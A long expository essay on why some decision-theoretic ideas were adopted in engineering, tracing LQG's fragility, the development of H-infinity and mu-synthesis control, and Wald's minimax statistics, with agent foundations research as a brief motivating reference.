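# What determines whether abstract decision theory changes engineering practice

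## Decision rules, worst cases and what it means to change practice

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. Economists, statisticians and engineers use different parts of it, to different degrees. H-infinity control, a way of designing automatic controllers to handle the worst disturbance they might meet, began as theorems and was later used on spacecraft. The statistical theory that Abraham Wald published in 1950 contains a closely related worst-case idea, which statisticians know well but seldom use as their default. Other theories were published but not put into practice. Researchers in agent foundations, who prove theorems about idealised reasoning agents in the hope of making AI systems safer, now have a practical reason to ask why these histories differ.

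### One table, three answers

A decision problem consists of actions, states and losses. Actions are the available options, states (or "states of nature") are the ways the world might be, and a loss is a number that measures how badly an action turns out in a given state. Suppose an engineer must choose among three actions. The two possible states are ordinary conditions, with probability 0.9, and a rare fault, with probability 0.1. Action A provides no protection against the fault, B provides a lot, and C provides a little.

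| Action | Loss in ordinary conditions (0.9) | Loss in the fault (0.1) | Expected loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.1 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 9 | 2 |

The economist Charles Manski notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theorists agree nobody should take an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. That principle rules out none of the three actions here, because each does better than each of the others in one of the two states, so the engineer needs a further criterion.

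The oldest candidate rule, which dates from the 1700s, is to minimise expected loss, the average of the losses weighted by their probabilities. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for A, 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.1 for B, and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7 for C, so the engineer chooses A. Under minimax, the engineer ignores the probabilities and chooses the option with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 10, 7 and 9, so the choice is B.

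Minimax regret selects the action with the smallest worst-case regret. An action's regret in a state is its loss minus the loss of the best action for that state. In ordinary conditions the best action is A, with a loss of 0, so the regrets of A, B and C are 0, 6 and 2. In the fault the best is B, with a loss of 7, and the regrets are 3, 0 and 2. The worst regrets are therefore 3, 6 and 2, so the choice is C. Manski observes that people sometimes confuse the two worst-case criteria, which agree only in special cases. In one such case, every state has an action with zero loss, so regret equals loss. Estimating a quantity is an example, because a perfect guess has zero loss whatever the true value is.

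The criteria also differ in the information they require. Expected loss requires a probability, although a rough one may be enough, since A remains the best choice in the table until the chance of the fault exceeds two thirds. Minimax requires no probability and selects B even if the chance of the fault is one in a million. The engineer then accepts a loss of 6 in ordinary conditions, where the loss under A would have been zero. Engineers call this conservatism, which means giving up ordinary performance to guard against cases that are unlikely or impossible.

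Minimax regret tends towards compromise. C's losses equal the average losses from using A in two thirds of cases and B in the rest. Manski shows that a planner who can split a population between two uncertain treatments will do so under minimax regret, but will give everyone the same treatment under the plain worst-case criterion. A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an action nobody would take can change the choice. For example, an action D that loses 20 in ordinary conditions and 1 in the fault would not be chosen under any of the three criteria, but adding it lowers the best available loss in the fault from 7 to 1. The worst regrets of A, B and C become 9, 6 and 8, so the choice moves from C to B.

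All three criteria can judge a whole procedure as well as a single action. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, follow Wald in defining a decision rule as a mapping from data to an action. A rule's risk in a given state is its average loss over the data that could arise in that state, and a minimax rule makes the highest risk across the listed states as low as possible. The guarantee covers only those states. In Manski's account, decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and cannot help with possibilities that nobody thought to list.

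### Controllers and idealised agents

A controller is a decision rule that runs over and over. Feedback means measuring what a system is doing and using the measurement to correct it. Engineers call the system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a heated room, and the controller is the algorithm that turns measurements into commands. The commonest kind is the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), which works from the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement:

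u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e dt + k_d de/dt

Here u is the command, and the three constants k are settings that an engineer tunes. In a cold room, the first term raises the heat in proportion to the current shortfall. The second term acts on the accumulated shortfall and keeps adding heat as long as any shortfall remains, so the room cannot settle at the wrong temperature. The third term responds to the rate of change and reduces the heat when the room is warming fast.

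A PID controller in effect predicts the near future by extending the present trend in a straight line. More advanced controllers predict with a mathematical model of the plant (Åström and Hägglund, 2020, *PID Control*). Their predictions are better, but relying on a model introduces a weakness, because no plant behaves exactly as its equations do. Control engineers use worst-case reasoning to deal with this discrepancy, which is called model uncertainty. In decision theory's terms, the possible disturbances and modelling errors are the states, some measure of the resulting error is the loss, and the engineer looks for the controller with the smallest worst-case loss.

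Agent foundations is much further from use in any plant. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists topics including realistic models of the world, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, designs that tolerate error, and the specification of values. *Some summaries of agent foundations work* distinguishes normative work, on the principles a theoretically perfect agent would follow, from descriptive work, on the properties real agents tend to have. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes days spent reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, with no experiments. The hoped-for results include a precise concept of a corrigible agent, one that people can correct.

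### Four levels of uptake

"Adopted" can mean several things. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven ways governments use social research. For mathematical theories in engineering, four levels of adoption are enough, and they differ in how close the theory comes to the working system.

The weakest link between decision theory and practice is shared vocabulary. Researchers planning a randomised trial usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Armstrong and colleagues express this convention as a loss function that treats a false positive as four times as bad as a missed effect. This makes the convention easier to argue about, but researchers had settled on the figures without weighing the harm of either error.

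A theory may also be a benchmark for methods that came from elsewhere. A statistician with a new estimator will typically simulate it many times and compare its bias and variance with those of other estimators, often without naming a criterion for choosing the best one. The statistician Lawrence Brown was referring to this habit when he wrote, in a passage Armstrong and colleagues quote, that "the spirit of decision theory is pervasive in contemporary statistical research".

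At the third level, engineers use the theory as a design method, though they may install something simpler. Airliners are the standard example. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial aircraft still fly on PID loops whose settings change with flight conditions, but that the engineers who design and verify those loops use advanced control theory extensively. The theory's contribution would not be visible from the flight software alone, and interviews with the designers might overstate it if they were the only evidence.

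At the fourth level, the theory produces a component that runs in a deployed system. Since 2007, the disk-drive maker Seagate has shipped billions of drive suspensions whose main feedback controller comes from mu-synthesis, a method closely related to H-infinity design.

Purchases and installations can greatly overstate how much a technology is used. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) studied information technologies that many firms acquire but few deploy, and called the difference the assimilation gap. Even installation is weak evidence of use. Åström and Hägglund cite a 1993 report by David Ender, of the firm Techmation, that more than 30% of installed industrial controllers, most of them ordinary ones, were running in manual, with an operator setting the output by hand.

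### Conditions that might explain the difference

Eight conditions come up often enough, in engineers' own accounts or in the logic of the problem, to deserve a test.

- A client with a pressing problem. Airbus turned to model-based fault detection on the A380 because new actuators and stricter load requirements had ruled out its older signal-processing methods.
- A fit between the uncertainty the theory assumes and the uncertainty engineers really face. Flight-control designers can start from equations of motion, whereas most process plants have to be modelled from measured data, so the errors in the two kinds of model need not look alike.
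- Computability. Processors inside products are often several generations behind those in desktop machines, and in 2012 some thermostat makers were still using 8-bit chips.
- Software. An algorithm in a paper needs code, and the code needs connections to sensors, actuators and the rest of the automation. Seagate worked with university-sponsored researchers to build its own tools for designing and analysing controllers.
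- Movement of people. Samad and colleagues, who belong to the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, think companies often do best to hire the researchers along with the research.
- Certification. Where a regulator must approve a system, checking a controller can take longer than designing it. The committee members give this as part of the reason that airliners keep their PID loops while refineries run model-based predictive controllers.
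- The cost of failure. An engineer on site can retune the controller of a single reactor. A flaw in the controller of a car or an implant is in every copy sold, and the remedy is a recall.
- The strength of the existing method. A newcomer competes with a solution that people have refined over many years, and it has to be better by enough to pay for the change.

Control engineers have wrongly predicted that newer methods would replace PID control. In 1982 the team behind Novatune, an adaptive controller made by the Swedish firm ASEA, announced that PID control would soon be obsolete. At a conference in 1989, advocates of predictive control compared using the simpler PI controller to driving by the rear-view mirror and expected their own method to replace it. Åström and Hägglund contrasted these predictions with a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller, of Honeywell, which covered more than 11,000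 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper. It found that 98% of the regulatory controllers, the ones that act directly on the process, used PID feedback. Predictive control had spread through the same industries without replacing PID, largely as an upper layer that adjusts the targets of the PID loops beneath it.

These conditions tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Commercial aviation has severe consequences for failure, slow certification, old hardware and well-tuned existing controllers, so if a theory is not adopted there, any of these conditions could be the reason. It is also unclear whether each condition helps or hinders adoption, since severe consequences are a reason to design for the worst case but also a reason to keep a proven controller.

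### The trouble with remembered cases

Most well-known stories about theory and practice are success stories, and we cannot tell from successes alone what caused them. Suppose 90 of 100 theories had an energetic champion in industry, and 9 of those 90 reached practice, as did 1 of the 10 without a champion. The success rate is 10% in both groups, so the champions made no difference. A historian who studied only the 10 successes would find that 9 had champions and conclude that champions matter, having missed the 81 failures that also had them.

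One commenter on Altair's essay raised the same objection, arguing that people hear about elegant mathematics only when it later proves useful, and that the overwhelming majority of pure mathematics never will. Another agreed that this selection effect exists, but replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a base rate of success leaves out how valuable the rare successes are. Both points are valid, but while the reply is a reason to keep funding long shots, it doesn't help predict which ones will succeed.

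In *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, Fichman (2004) points out that most studies of new information technology assume the innovation is beneficial. This assumption biases researchers toward looking to the adopter to explain every failure to adopt, when some theories go unused because they would not have helped.

The record is missing successes too. Members of the control federation's industry committee know of advanced methods in successful products that companies have never publicised, either to keep them confidential or because they had no reason to publish. The published cases therefore underrepresent both failures and successes. More useful evidence comes from comparisons that were not chosen because a method had succeeded: the same theory in two industries, two methods on the same task, or a forecast made before the outcome was known,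 like Novatune's.

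## What H-infinity control theory proves

H-infinity control grew out of disappointment with an earlier theory, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which control theorists developed from about 1960. LQG control applies the expected-loss criterion to feedback. The designer assumes a model of the plant and of the random noise acting on it, and a computer finds the controller with the smallest average squared error. The model summarises the plant's condition in a list of numbers x, called the state, which for an aircraft might include height, speed and pitch angle:

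dx/dt = Ax + Bu + noise

y = Cx + noise

The commands are u, the measurements are y, and A, B and C are matrices of constants. The designer picks weights Q and R, which set how heavily errors and large commands are penalised, and the controller minimises the average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. A Kalman filter in the controller estimates the state x by running a copy of the model and correcting it with each measurement. A set of gains then converts the estimate into commands.

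Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979) report in *Optimal Linear Control* that, with few exceptions, the theory had not delivered the optimal performance, guaranteed stability, coordinated use of several controls and design by computer that it had promised. Practising engineers had felt no need for the theory because their existing methods could handle the problems they had. The report concluded a programme that Honeywell started in 1974, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, to close the gap between the theory and design practice.

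Meanwhile, attempts to use LQG on realistic problems were going badly. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) begins the story in 1975 at an MIT laboratory headed by Michael Athans, until then a leading proponent of LQG. Athans had been a consultant on a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Researchers who applied LQG to the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that the "pure" theory had weaknesses that designers would have to correct with common sense. The F-8C study is in the open literature, but the Trident story rests on remarks Athans made at a 1979 workshop, which Safonov, his former student, retold almost twenty years later.

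Both designs lacked an adequate stability margin. A feedback loop is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away, and its margin is how far the plant can differ from the model before those effects grow instead. Designers of single loops had worked with margins for decades. Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran complained in 1971 that LQG ignored them, and Athans himself wrote that year that modelling inaccuracy looked like the most pressing problem. Neither warning had much effect. By 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older methods, so many would not have known what the new theory left out.

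### An optimal controller that fails at one per cent

The first results on LQG's margins were encouraging. In a 1975 master's thesis at MIT, P. K. Wong proved that if sensors measure every element of the state, the optimal controller stays stable when the strength of every actuator falls by half or rises without limit. Few plants have that many sensors, so LQG includes a Kalman filter to estimate the state. The Honeywell group had initially assumed that studying the fully measured case would be enough. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), written by one of the group's consultants, showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins once the filter is in the loop.

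The proof is a small example, with A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0]. Written out, the plant is:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

where w is a random disturbance and v is sensor noise. Left alone, both states grow. The designer penalises (x₁ + x₂)² with weight q and u² with weight 1, and assumes that the disturbance has intensity σ. The optimal command is then −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the gap between the measured and the predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

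Now suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if both of these hold:

1 + (1 − m)fd > 0

f + d − 4 + 2(m − 1)fd > 0

If q and σ are both 60, then f = d = 10 and fd = 100. The first condition requires m to be below 1.01, and the second requires it to be above 0.92. (The full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93.) An actuator 2% stronger than specified would therefore make this optimal loop unstable. If sensors measured both states, no filter would be necessary, and the same gain of 10 would give a stable loop for any m above 0.2.

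An optimal design can be this fragile because the criterion refers only to the model. The squared error is averaged over noise with m fixed at 1, so the optimisation does not penalise a controller for depending on m being exactly 1. The Kalman filter also uses the assumed actuator strength to predict the effect of each command. If the actuator is stronger than assumed, the prediction is wrong, and both conditions contain the error (m − 1) multiplied by the product of the filter's gain, d, and the controller's gain, f. Penalising errors more heavily raises f, and assuming more noise raises d. With f = d = 100, the loop fails at m = 1.0001. Doyle remarked that engineers had often regarded these two adjustments as ways to make a design less sensitive.

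Seiler (2019) points out in *Robust Control* that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error, will converge to the same fragile controller on Doyle's plant if it has enough data. Adding more process noise during training made the margins smaller. Noise and model error are different kinds of uncertainty, and training with one does not prepare a controller for the other. In a test on a simplified flexible structure, Seiler's group recovered robustness by randomly varying the gain and phase at the plant's input during training.

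A counterexample shows that LQG designs can be fragile, not that they usually are. Doyle advised checking the margins of each design. By 1979 the Honeywell group had a partial remedy, which was to add fictitious noise at the plant's input when calculating the filter. As the designer increases this noise, the margins approach those of the fully measured case, but the estimates become less accurate. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) called the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" and said the known guarantees had no practical value. The episode's lasting result was the demand for a theory in which the designer could state how wrong the model might be.

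### One measure for disturbances and modelling errors

If a sine wave enters a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency eventually comes out, larger or smaller by a factor that depends on the frequency. The H-infinity norm of the system is the largest of these factors:

‖G‖∞ = the peak of |G(jω)| over all frequencies ω

For a system with several inputs and outputs, the factor at each frequency is the largest amplification over all combinations of inputs. Kwakernaak (1993) explains in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* that the square of the H-infinity norm is also the largest ratio of output energy to input energy that any input signal with finite energy can produce.

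LQG control corresponds to a different norm, H2, which averages over frequencies. The two norms can rank designs differently. If the damping of a lightly damped structure, such as a long boom, falls by a factor of ten, the peak gain at its resonance rises tenfold, but its root-mean-square response to noise spread evenly over all frequencies rises only about 3.2 times, because the resonance covers a narrow band.

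The peak matters for stability because of the small-gain theorem, which George Zames and Irwin Sandberg developed in the 1960s. If two stable systems feed each other in a loop, the loop is stable when the product of their gains is less than 1. With a product of 0.5, a signal of size 1 has size at most 0.5 after one circuit and at most 0.25 after two, so the total never exceeds 2. If the product is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't apply, and the loop may or may not be stable.

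To apply the theorem to modelling errors, an engineer redraws the feedback loop with the error as one system and everything else as the other. Let P be the model of the plant and C the controller. If the real plant differs from the model at frequency ω by a relative error of at most W(ω), everything else in the loop has the gain T = PC/(1 + PC), and the loop is stable for every such error if

‖WT‖∞ < 1

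T can be as large as 5 at a frequency where the model is accurate to within 20%, but it has to stay below 0.5 where the model could be wrong by 200%. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, at least one error within the stated limits will destabilise the loop. Doyle described this in 1996 as what robust control had added to the small-gain methods of the 1960s, which had given only sufficient conditions.

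The test reveals the flaw in the LQG example. With f = d = 10, the size of T peaks at 100 at zero frequency, so the loop tolerates a relative error of 1/100, the same 1% that the stability conditions gave. The peak is narrow, so an average over all frequencies would give it little weight.

Feedback multiplies a disturbance at the plant's output by S = 1/(1 + PC), so a designer can also keep disturbances small by requiring the peak of a weighted S to be below 1. This requirement competes with keeping T small, because S + T = 1 at every frequency. Engineers usually make S small at low frequencies, where disturbances tend to be concentrated, and T small at high frequencies, where models are poor. A theorem that Hendrik Bode published in 1945 also implies that, in most practical loops, pushing S down in one band of frequencies pushes it up in another.

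Zames had a mathematical reason for preferring the peak to an average. The peak gain of two systems in series is never more than the product of their separate peak gains, so an engineer can bound the behaviour of a whole loop from its parts. Zames (1981) notes in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* that the average-squared measure lacks this property. In 1982, Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein treated performance as a kind of robustness, so that one calculation can check both performance and robustness. A requirement that errors be no larger than disturbances is mathematically the same as a requirement that the loop stay stable when a fictitious system, with gain up to 1, feeds the errors back in as disturbances.

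### The disturbance as an opponent

Since the H-infinity norm measures a worst case, minimising it is a minimax problem, and control theorists often describe it as a game. One player chooses the disturbance to make the errors large, and the other chooses the commands to keep them small. In practice the designer sets a target γ and looks for a controller that keeps the energy of the errors below γ² times the energy of the disturbance, for every disturbance.

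A water tank shows how the game changes a design. Let x be the error in the water level, u the adjustment to the inflow and w an unplanned flow, so that dx/dt = u + w. The objective weights level errors and adjustments equally, and the controller measures x and sets u = −kx. The formulas in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1989) reduce here to k²(1 − 1/γ²) = 1.

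| Target γ | Controller gain k | Worst-case gain | Average cost under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LQG) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.08 | 1.41 |

Aiming for γ = 2 barely raises the average cost. Aiming for 1.1 cuts the worst-case gain by about a quarter from its LQG value but raises the average cost by 41%, which is conservatism in the sense of the previous section. No controller can reach a target of 1 or less, because it must offset a steady unplanned flow with an equal and opposite adjustment. The worst disturbance is proportional to the state, x. At γ = 1.1 it is 1.98x, an unplanned flow that always pushes the level further from its target, and the controller's adjustment of −2.40x is only just enough to overcome it.

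Real leaks, winds and waves do not adapt to the system's state to cause the most harm. Doyle conceded in 1996 that designing for an adversary who excites the peak frequency "would seem misguided" if it did not allow a common treatment of noise and modelling error. The main motive for using the H-infinity norm had been to keep the system stable when the model is wrong. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," he wrote of the decision to use it for performance as well.

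Given this concession, the success of H-infinity control gives little support to the idea that engineers should treat nature as hostile, but it does support worst-case reasoning about modelling errors, where the designer often knows a limit on the error but has no probabilities for it. Zames would also have defended worst-case reasoning for some disturbances. His example was audio equipment, where the disturbance is often one narrow-band signal somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and the designer cannot know its frequency in advance. For the more common case of broadband noise, Doyle's 1996 paper describes work by Fernando Paganini that brought average-case noise back into the theory while keeping the worst case for modelling errors. By then, researchers had spent nearly twenty years on a framework whose developers regarded its treatment of noise as a compromise.

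### From a conference paper to a usable formula

The mathematics existed well before engineers had a use for it. In 1966 Zames published his work on small gains and remarked that coarse information about a system might be enough to predict its general behaviour. In 1967 Juraj Medanic applied game theory to controllers that tolerate uncertainty. Safonov and Fan write that in 1975 control theorists still regarded the small-gain theorem as "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists". Within about a year of the disappointing LQG studies, Safonov and Athans were using it to calculate stability margins. The timing suggests that engineers adopted the mathematics when they had a problem they wanted to solve with it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because computing also changed over those years, and the Honeywell group took the idea of plotting singular values (the measure of amplification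 for several inputs) from Alan Laub, an MIT specialist in matrix computation.

A small group connected theorists with industry. Gunter Stein of Honeywell spent a year as a half-time professor at MIT, then returned to Minneapolis and hired Nils Sandell, Doyle and Safonov as consultants. They presented their robustness tests at a conference in 1978, and Sandell organised a workshop the next year for more than thirty researchers. Doyle also rewrote the proofs for linear systems, using a stability criterion familiar to control engineers, because he knew the nonlinear theory intimidated people.

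In *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, Athans (1984) describes the MIT side of this exchange. Over 18 years the grant paid out about $1.3 million and supported 51 doctoral students. Zames was one of NASA's first monitors for it. Athans believed that universities should leave real applications to industry, and he called the group's work on aircraft and spacecraft "feasibility studies". The studies were meant to find where a theory broke down on realistic problems, so that the group could decide which theory to work on next. The paper is a final report to a sponsor, so it dwells on success, but like Safonov and Fan, Athans reports that trials on realistic plants shaped the theoretical agenda.

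Zames presented the H-infinity problem in October 1979 and published it in 1981. He had long distinguished between plants that engineers can model precisely, for example from Newton's laws, and plants that they can describe only approximately, such as multi-stage amplifiers with imperfect components (*The Legacy of George Zames* (1998)). He wanted to know how much feedback could achieve for the second kind. Some plants first move the wrong way when they receive a command, which appears in their equations as a "right half-plane zero". Zames proved that such a zero sets a lower limit on the weighted peak of S, whatever the controller. Without such zeros, and with a perfect model, the designer can make the peak as small as desired, but uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can do.

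The 1981 paper solved only simple cases. Doyle presented a general solution in 1984, in lecture notes for a workshop run by Honeywell and the Office of Naval Research. His method started with a formula for all the controllers that stabilise the plant, then turned the design into a problem of approximating one function by another. Two more conversions turned this into a problem that Keith Glover had already solved. The method was correct but hard to use, because it required solving several Riccati equations (the matrix equations central to LQG design), each larger than the one before. The controllers it produced tended to have far more states than the plant.

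The 1989 paper by Doyle and colleagues replaced this procedure with two Riccati equations, the same number as in LQG design. A controller that meets the target γ exists if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The first equation has a suitable solution X, which means that a controller with full information could meet the target.
2. The second has a suitable solution Y, which is the matching condition for estimating the state from the measurements.
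3. The largest eigenvalue of the product XY is less than γ², so that the control and estimation parts are compatible.

If all three hold, the paper gives an explicit formula for a controller with no more states than the plant. To find the best γ, a computer tries a value, checks the conditions, moves the value up or down and repeats. This controller resembles an LQG controller, except that its filter also allows for the worst disturbance. As γ increases without limit, that allowance disappears and the formula gives the LQG controller.

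Its resemblance to LQG made the theory easier to learn. Doyle and colleagues derived the LQG solution alongside the new one because control engineers already understood it. Stein had taught a version of the formulas at a tutorial workshop in 1987, and by the time the full paper appeared, several software packages were under development. Formulas simple enough for a tutorial had taken roughly eight years to arrive after Zames's first presentation. Some of that delay was avoidable, because E. F. Mageirou and Yu-Chi Ho had published a game-theoretic solution of much the same kind in 1977, before anyone used the name H-infinity. Other researchers arrived at it independently about ten years later.

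### Several errors at once

The small-gain test becomes too cautious when a plant has several separate sources of error, but testing each source alone can miss instability. In an invented loop with two actuators, whose relative errors at some frequency are δ₁ and δ₂, instability begins when 100δ₁δ₂ reaches 1. An engineer who varies one error while holding the other at zero will find that the loop tolerates errors of any size. But if both actuators are off by 10% in the same direction, then 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 and the loop is on the edge of instability. Doyle published an example of this danger in 1979, and the Honeywell group concluded that margins for one loop at a time were inadequate for plants with several inputs.

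The small-gain test errs in the other direction. The rest of the loop in this example has the matrix M = [0 100; 1 0], whose largest amplification is 100, so the test certifies stability only for errors up to 1/100, or 1%. It is this strict because it covers errors of every form, including a leak from one actuator's channel into the other's, and a 1% leak in the wrong direction would destabilize this loop. If the two actuators are physically separate, so that neither leaks into the other, the true limit is 10%.

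Changing units removes the discrepancy. If the engineer measures one channel in units ten times larger, M becomes [0 10; 10 0]. The largest amplification is now 10, so the test gives the correct limit, 1/10. The change of units alters a leak between channels but leaves two separate errors unchanged. Safonov defined the exact margin for separate errors in 1980, and in 1982 Doyle introduced its reciprocal, the structured singular value μ, which is 10 in this example.

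Doyle also proved that the best choice of units gives the exact value of μ when there are up to three separate errors of the kind considered here. With more than three, it gives a safe limit that may be too strict. Safonov and Doyle then showed that finding the best units is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. Mu-synthesis, the method Seagate used for its disk drives, alternates between choosing the units and designing an H-infinity controller for them.

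### Choices the theorems leave to the engineer

All of these guarantees hold for a set of errors that the engineer has to specify. One way to choose the set is to measure the hardware. Seiler shows measured frequency responses of voice-coil motors plotted over the simple model used for design. The curves vary from unit to unit and differ more from the model at higher frequencies, and an engineer could choose W(ω) large enough to cover them all. The method works less well when the uncertainty is in a single physical constant. Kwakernaak warns that an error limit wide enough to cover a large change in one constant also includes many errors that could never occur, some of which would change the order of the plant's equations. The test may then reject a controller that would have worked.

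The engineer must also choose the weights, because without them the mathematics gives useless answers. In every physical loop S approaches 1 at high frequencies, so its unweighted peak doesn't measure how well the controller suppresses slow disturbances. Minimising T alone doesn't help either. If the plant is stable and every possible error leaves it stable, the most robust controller is C = 0, which makes T zero but does nothing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain a weight as a filter that gives an arbitrary input the frequency content of the expected disturbance, for example by strengthening its low frequencies. The engineer has to judge which disturbances to expect, and the theorems cannot be used to check that judgement.

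At the 1989 American Control Conference, Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel called turning performance and robustness specifications into an H-infinity problem "the most interesting and difficult step". They knew both the theory and the design work, since Khargonekar had published the two-equation solution with three co-authors, and Kaminer and Robel had worked on the design at Boeing.

Using an H-infinity formula does not by itself make a controller robust. An engineer who lists only noise as the disturbance and sets a large γ on Doyle's 1978 plant will get nearly the same controller as the one that fails when the actuator is 1% too strong. To protect against the actuator error, the engineer has to include it in the problem. The 1989 theorems also apply only to linear plants whose properties don't change over time, whereas the Trident controller had failed in a nonlinear simulation. Seiler noted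 in 2019 that there were still few numerically reliable ways to check the robustness of systems that change over time, such as launch vehicles.

The 1989 formulas also do not let the engineer choose the form of the controller. They treat the weights as part of the plant, so a ten-state aircraft model with four states of weighting filters leads to a controller with fourteen states. The formulas give no way to find the best PID controller, which has three settings. Software that can optimise a controller of fixed form arrived about two decades later.

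## Why the minimax rule did not become the statistician's default

Statisticians had a general theory of worst-case decisions forty years before George Zames presented the H-infinity problem. Abraham Wald published the first version in 1939 and a full account, *Statistical Decision Functions*, in 1950. Leading statisticians admired the theory, but few adopted its minimax rule as their usual way of choosing a method.

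### Wald's game against Nature

Before Wald, statisticians treated estimation and hypothesis testing as separate subjects. Wald treated both as problems of deciding what to do, as Giocoli (2011) explains in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the idea. Wald left the choice of the loss L to the user, because he thought that neither mathematics nor statistics could settle how much an error matters. If θ is the truth and X is the data, a decision rule δ has the risk, or average loss:

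R(θ, δ) = E_θ[L(θ, δ(X))]

Each rule has a curve of risks, one for every possible truth, and the curves of two sensible rules usually cross. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every possible truth and better for some, and there are normally a great many admissible rules. Among them, the Bayes rule for a given prior (a probability distribution over the possible truths) has the lowest average risk under that prior, and the minimax rule has the lowest maximum risk.

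In 1945 Wald recast the problem as a two-person game of the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had analysed the year before. Nature picks θ, the statistician picks δ, and the statistician loses R(θ, δ). Players in such games may randomise, and a randomised choice of θ is a prior. Nature's best strategy is the least favourable prior, the one that gives the statistician the highest average risk even after the best reply. Under fairly general conditions, the minimax rule is the Bayes rule for this prior. In 1947 Wald also proved that for any rule outside the Bayes class there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well. A statistician who distrusts priors can still use them to find good rules, as Wald did.

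Wald recommended minimax only mildly. He conceded that Nature does not want to harm anyone, but wrote that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He had already solved one urgent wartime problem with a method of testing munitions that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. But in 1950, a few months before he died in an air crash, he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the general theory had explicit solutions in relatively few special cases.

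### A proportion from a hundred items

A problem with an explicit solution shows what statisticians would have had to accept if they had adopted the minimax rule. An inspector examines 100 items, finds X defective, and wants to estimate the true defect rate p under squared-error loss. The ordinary estimate, X/100, has risk p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 when p is one half.

Suppose the inspector adds 2a imaginary items to the sample, half of them defective. The estimate becomes (X + a)/(100 + 2a), and its risk, the variance plus the squared bias, is

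[a² + (100 − 4a²) p(1 − p)] / (100 + 2a)²

Setting a = 5 makes the term in p vanish. The estimate (X + 5)/110 has risk 25/12,100, or 0.00207, whatever the true rate.

This estimate is also the Bayes rule for a beta prior with both parameters equal to 5, which is bell-shaped and centred on one half. This makes it minimax, because any rule with a peak risk below 0.00207 would also have an average risk below 0.00207 under this prior, and no rule can have a lower average than the Bayes rule.

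| True rate | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 | Average value of (X + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 | 0.136 |
| 0.29 | 0.00206 | 0.00207 | 0.309 |
| 0.50 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 | 0.500 |

The ordinary estimate has lower risk than the minimax estimate whenever the true rate is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. Minimax lowers the peak risk by 17%, but it more than doubles the risk at a true rate of 0.1 and multiplies it by 21 at 0.01. An inspector who used minimax and found no defects would report a rate of 4.5%. Few factories have defect rates near one half, so in this setting the inspector would be accepting higher risk to guard against a case that hardly ever arises.

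The minimax rule has less advantage in larger samples. With 10,000 items, it lowers the maximum risk by only 2% and is better only when the defect rate is between about 0.43 and 0.57. It also adds 100 imaginary items instead of 10, so the least favourable prior is more tightly concentrated around one half. An inspector's sincere opinion about a factory's defect rate would not change just because he planned to look at more items.

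The worst case does less harm in this example than it did with the fragile LQG controller of the previous section. An actuator 2% too strong made that feedback loop unstable, whereas a statistician who ignores the worst case here loses a little accuracy, since the ordinary estimate's maximum risk is 21% above the minimax level.

In other common problems, the minimax rule would change nothing. Armstrong and colleagues note that the ordinary estimate of the difference between two averages of normally distributed data is already minimax. The minimax criterion also depends on the choice of loss, although it doesn't require a prior. The inspector could make X/100 the minimax rule by dividing the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors count for more when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

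### Savage's defence and his change of mind

Leonard Savage, who had worked with Wald in a wartime research group at Columbia University, reviewed Wald's 1950 book for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. According to Giocoli, Savage objected that Wald had not separated loss from regret, and that minimising the worst plain loss could lead people to ignore good evidence.

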